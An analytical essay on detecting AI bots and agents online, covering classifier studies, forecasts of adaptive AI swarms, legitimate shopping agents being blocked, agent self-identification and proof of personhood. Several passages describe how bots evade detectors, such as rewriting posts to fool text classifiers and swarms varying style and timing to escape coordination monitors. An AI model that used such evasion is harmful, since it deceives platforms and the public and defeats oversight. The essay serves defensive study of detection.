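An account's history is another record that takes time or money to fake. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts. The one that used details such as an account's age, followers and profile had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for the one that used the text of a post and the profile description.

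Katyal then rewrote the bots' posts to resemble human ones in a few simple respects, such as the number of links. The text classifier's AUC on the test accounts fell from 0.842 to 0.785. A harsher test, which altered the text measurements directly, reduced it to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. Neither test could affect the account-history classifier, because neither changed anything it measured.

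The accounts were also unusually easy to separate. The typical human had nearly 10,000 followers and the typical bot about 175, and Twitter had verified 46% of the humans and 1% of the bots. A classifier could do well on these accounts by distinguishing well-known accounts from obscure ones. It might then wrongly flag ordinary users with small followings.

The bots in that collection were about four years old on average, but most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, so their age would have made them look more genuine. Katyal acknowledges that operators can buy old accounts, take over genuine ones or wait for new ones to age. But buying an old account costs more than rewriting a post with a language model, which is almost free.

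### Better agents and longer records

Traces may fade because agents can now easily vary their behaviour. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal and adapt to the people they meet. Many detectors of coordinated accounts look for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. Agents with different slang, photographs and posting rhythms would give those detectors less to find, and one operator could run thousands of them.

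This is an untested forecast, but its 22 authors include Menczer, who helped discover fox8. If they are right, the group methods that made bot detection work again in 2017 could fail as the earlier methods did.

Frank Teruel of the bot-defence company Arkose Labs writes in ASIS's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI* that legitimate and malicious agents have identical technical characteristics. Yet he also recommends looking for signs of virtual machines, proxy networks and simultaneous identical actions, which would help only if agents left some distinguishing traces. He may mean that these signs reveal automation, while other evidence is needed to reveal its purpose. He also suggests economic clues, such as a visitor that keeps making attempts when hardly any succeed.

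On the other side, agents that work longer have more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose an agent makes a revealing error once in 10,000 actions and takes 1,000 actions before it stops. The chance of at least one error is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%

A better agent might make such errors a tenth as often but take 20,000 actions:

1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 18%

The second agent is ten times as reliable but about twice as likely to reveal itself. A thousand such agents would make about 200 revealing errors in total. Agents will therefore become harder to find only if their error rates fall faster than their workloads grow, and nobody has measured both.

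An error by one account exposes the whole network only if investigators can connect the accounts. The fox8 accounts linked to the same three websites, and the agents on DseWiki left thousands of messages for one another in one place. If accounts share neither a server nor a target, each error may expose only the account that made it.

Investigators can also use AI. A language model helped researchers find DseWiki, and METR relied on agents to read OpenAI's records. Someone still has to check what such agents find, since METR's agents were often unreliable.

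The agents in the 2026 incidents are a poor guide to the traces left by operators who want to stay hidden, which may be far fewer. These agents were capable enough to attack real systems, but many put OpenAI's name in their usernames and wrote openly on public pages. This is good evidence that capable agents can be conspicuous when hiding isn't part of the task.

### Raising the cost of hiding

Schroeder and colleagues accept that no defence will stop every swarm and aim to make running one more expensive and more likely to fail. They propose that platforms monitor traffic continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits. By looking at coordination instead of content, platforms would not have to decide which opinions are true. But real political movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and operators could train their agents to imitate those movements.

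They also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts from accounts that seem to belong to a swarm and let users hide them. A swarm could abuse this by reporting its opponents as bots. To prepare for new tactics, researchers could run simulated swarms on artificial social networks and test detectors against them. *Better Safe Than Sorry* takes this approach on a smaller scale. The larger tests would have the same weakness as that paper if real swarms behaved differently from the simulated ones.

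The most dangerous proposal, according to the paper, is to deploy agents that reply to propaganda with clearly labelled corrections. A government could use such agents to drown out its critics. Schroeder and colleagues would allow the agents only with independent oversight and after someone had verified the manipulation.

Other measures are financial. Platforms could publish audited figures for bot traffic and refuse to share advertising revenue from a swarm's posts. Many have little reason to do so voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the audience they sell to advertisers. The paper therefore suggests that advertising markets and app stores could exclude platforms that don't comply. But badly designed rules could let a government punish platforms it dislikes.

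Finally, companies would have to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated activity, and have a process for correcting mistakes. Disclosure would help people who were wrongly flagged, but operators would also learn which of their accounts had been flagged.

### When the customer sends an agent

For years, a website that detected automation on its sign-in page could reasonably suspect an attack. That inference is much weaker now that millions of people use personal agents. Dots can schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Manic (2026), in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*, notes that Meta's engineers say Muse's browsing counts as the user's own activity.

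Suppose a shop gets 1,000 automated sign-in attempts a day, all from attackers, and has a detector that identifies automation perfectly. Every attempt it flags is an attack. If customers then start using agents to sign in, adding 4,000 automated attempts a day, the detector is still perfect, but only 1,000 of the 5,000 attempts it flags are attacks. Blocking every flagged attempt would also block the 4,000 made for customers.

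Several other warning signs have innocent explanations. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that Dots can run scheduled checks between conversations. A visitor that arrives at the same time every morning may be a Dot checking a price for its owner.

Since December 2, Dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login, after which the Dot stays signed in until the session expires. The Dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so the website would record a correct password arriving from an unfamiliar data centre. That used to be a good reason to suspect theft, but now the customer may have approved the login.

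Websites are already blocking legitimate agents by accident. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that checks that visitors are human had stopped agents even at Walmart, one of the partner companies. Amazon deliberately blocked Meta's agent Muse after Meta refused to remove it from Amazon's site, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

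A positive result from an agent detector could be a reason to refuse a visitor or to give its owner better service. To decide, the website needs to know what the visitor is doing and whether the site's rules allow it. Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, reports that most agent requests in one month went to product and search pages instead of checkout. That pattern fits agents that are comparing products, not trying passwords.

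A social network account that posts through an agent may express its owner's sincere opinion, and evidence of automation can't show whether it does. Schroeder and colleagues describe personal AI as a grey area because it could help people take part in politics if they lack time or don't speak the language well. They would expect such people to disclose the tool and not to impersonate anyone.

### Asking agents to identify themselves

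If honest agents signed their requests with Web Bot Auth, websites would have less need to guess which visitors are agents. The burden on websites is small once the standard is in place, but dishonest operators have no reason to use it. Teruel warns that relying on agents to identify themselves would leave a large gap, because malicious agents can visit a site the same way ordinary customers do.

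Even honest companies may hesitate to sign their agents' requests. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Amazon had to rely on its Conditions of Use because Muse had no declared name for the site's robots.txt file to exclude. A signature would have made Muse easier to recognise and therefore to block. If large websites mainly use signatures to keep agents out, companies will have less reason to provide them.

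Identification can also expose users to harm. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a hostile site could show misleading pages only to a particular model, or design pages that make it do extra work at its user's expense. A signature that named the agent's company could make this easier. If websites admitted only agents from companies they recognised, independent developers might have to buy access through a large company or disguise their agents as browsers.

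Meta, Walmart, Stripe and other companies are drafting an open standard for communication between agents and businesses, according to ClawBeat. An agent that places an order through a dedicated channel wouldn't need to imitate a person clicking through an online shop. Businesses would still have to decide which agents could use the channel.

### Proof of personhood

Another approach is to ask account holders to prove they are human, for example with an identity document or a biometric scan. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they list serious drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity document, biometric data threatens privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if they have to use their real names.

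The paper suggests letting people post anonymously once they are verified and asking them to verify again periodically. Cryptography can let a platform confirm that an account belongs to a verified person without learning which one. This protects privacy better, but the person still needs a credential from someone.

Proof of personhood doesn't show that a person wrote a post or clicked a button, because someone can verify an account and then hand it to an agent. It would mainly limit how many accounts one person can hold. If the limit were one account per person, a network of 1,000 accounts would need credentials borrowed, bought or stolen from about 1,000 people.

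The paper also proposes small subscription fees, which are less intrusive. They would deter only operators who earn very little from each account. By Smith's own calculation, each of his streaming bots brought in about $1,160 a year, and he was already paying for their subscriptions. A fee of a few dollars might matter more to a political network that earns nothing from its accounts. It would also be a barrier for genuine users who can't afford it or have no bank card.

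Teruel recommends requiring each visitor's computer to solve a computationally demanding puzzle. The puzzle must still be easy enough for an old phone, so it would add little to the cost of running an agent, whose operator already pays for a language model at every step. It would be more effective against simple scripts that make millions of requests.

### Reports from the companies that run the models

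Model providers can already connect posts to the accounts that generated them, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of what they find. Regular reporting would give investigators evidence that remains useful when an agent's timing or style changes, because it comes from the provider's own records. To collect that evidence, the provider has to keep and search its customers' conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

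Providers also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI has described many campaigns by other people, but it acknowledged its own agents' messages on DseWiki only after outside researchers reported them. A legal duty to report serious incidents would give providers less choice, if someone outside the company could check the reports.

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international institutions that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports. Vetted researchers would get access to data, with users' privacy protected. An impartial international body could investigate the most serious cross-border cases.

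Such a network could combine a provider's prompts with a platform's registration records, which investigators must now obtain separately. Both companies would have to cooperate, and the network would still have no prompts from an operator who ran a downloaded model at home.
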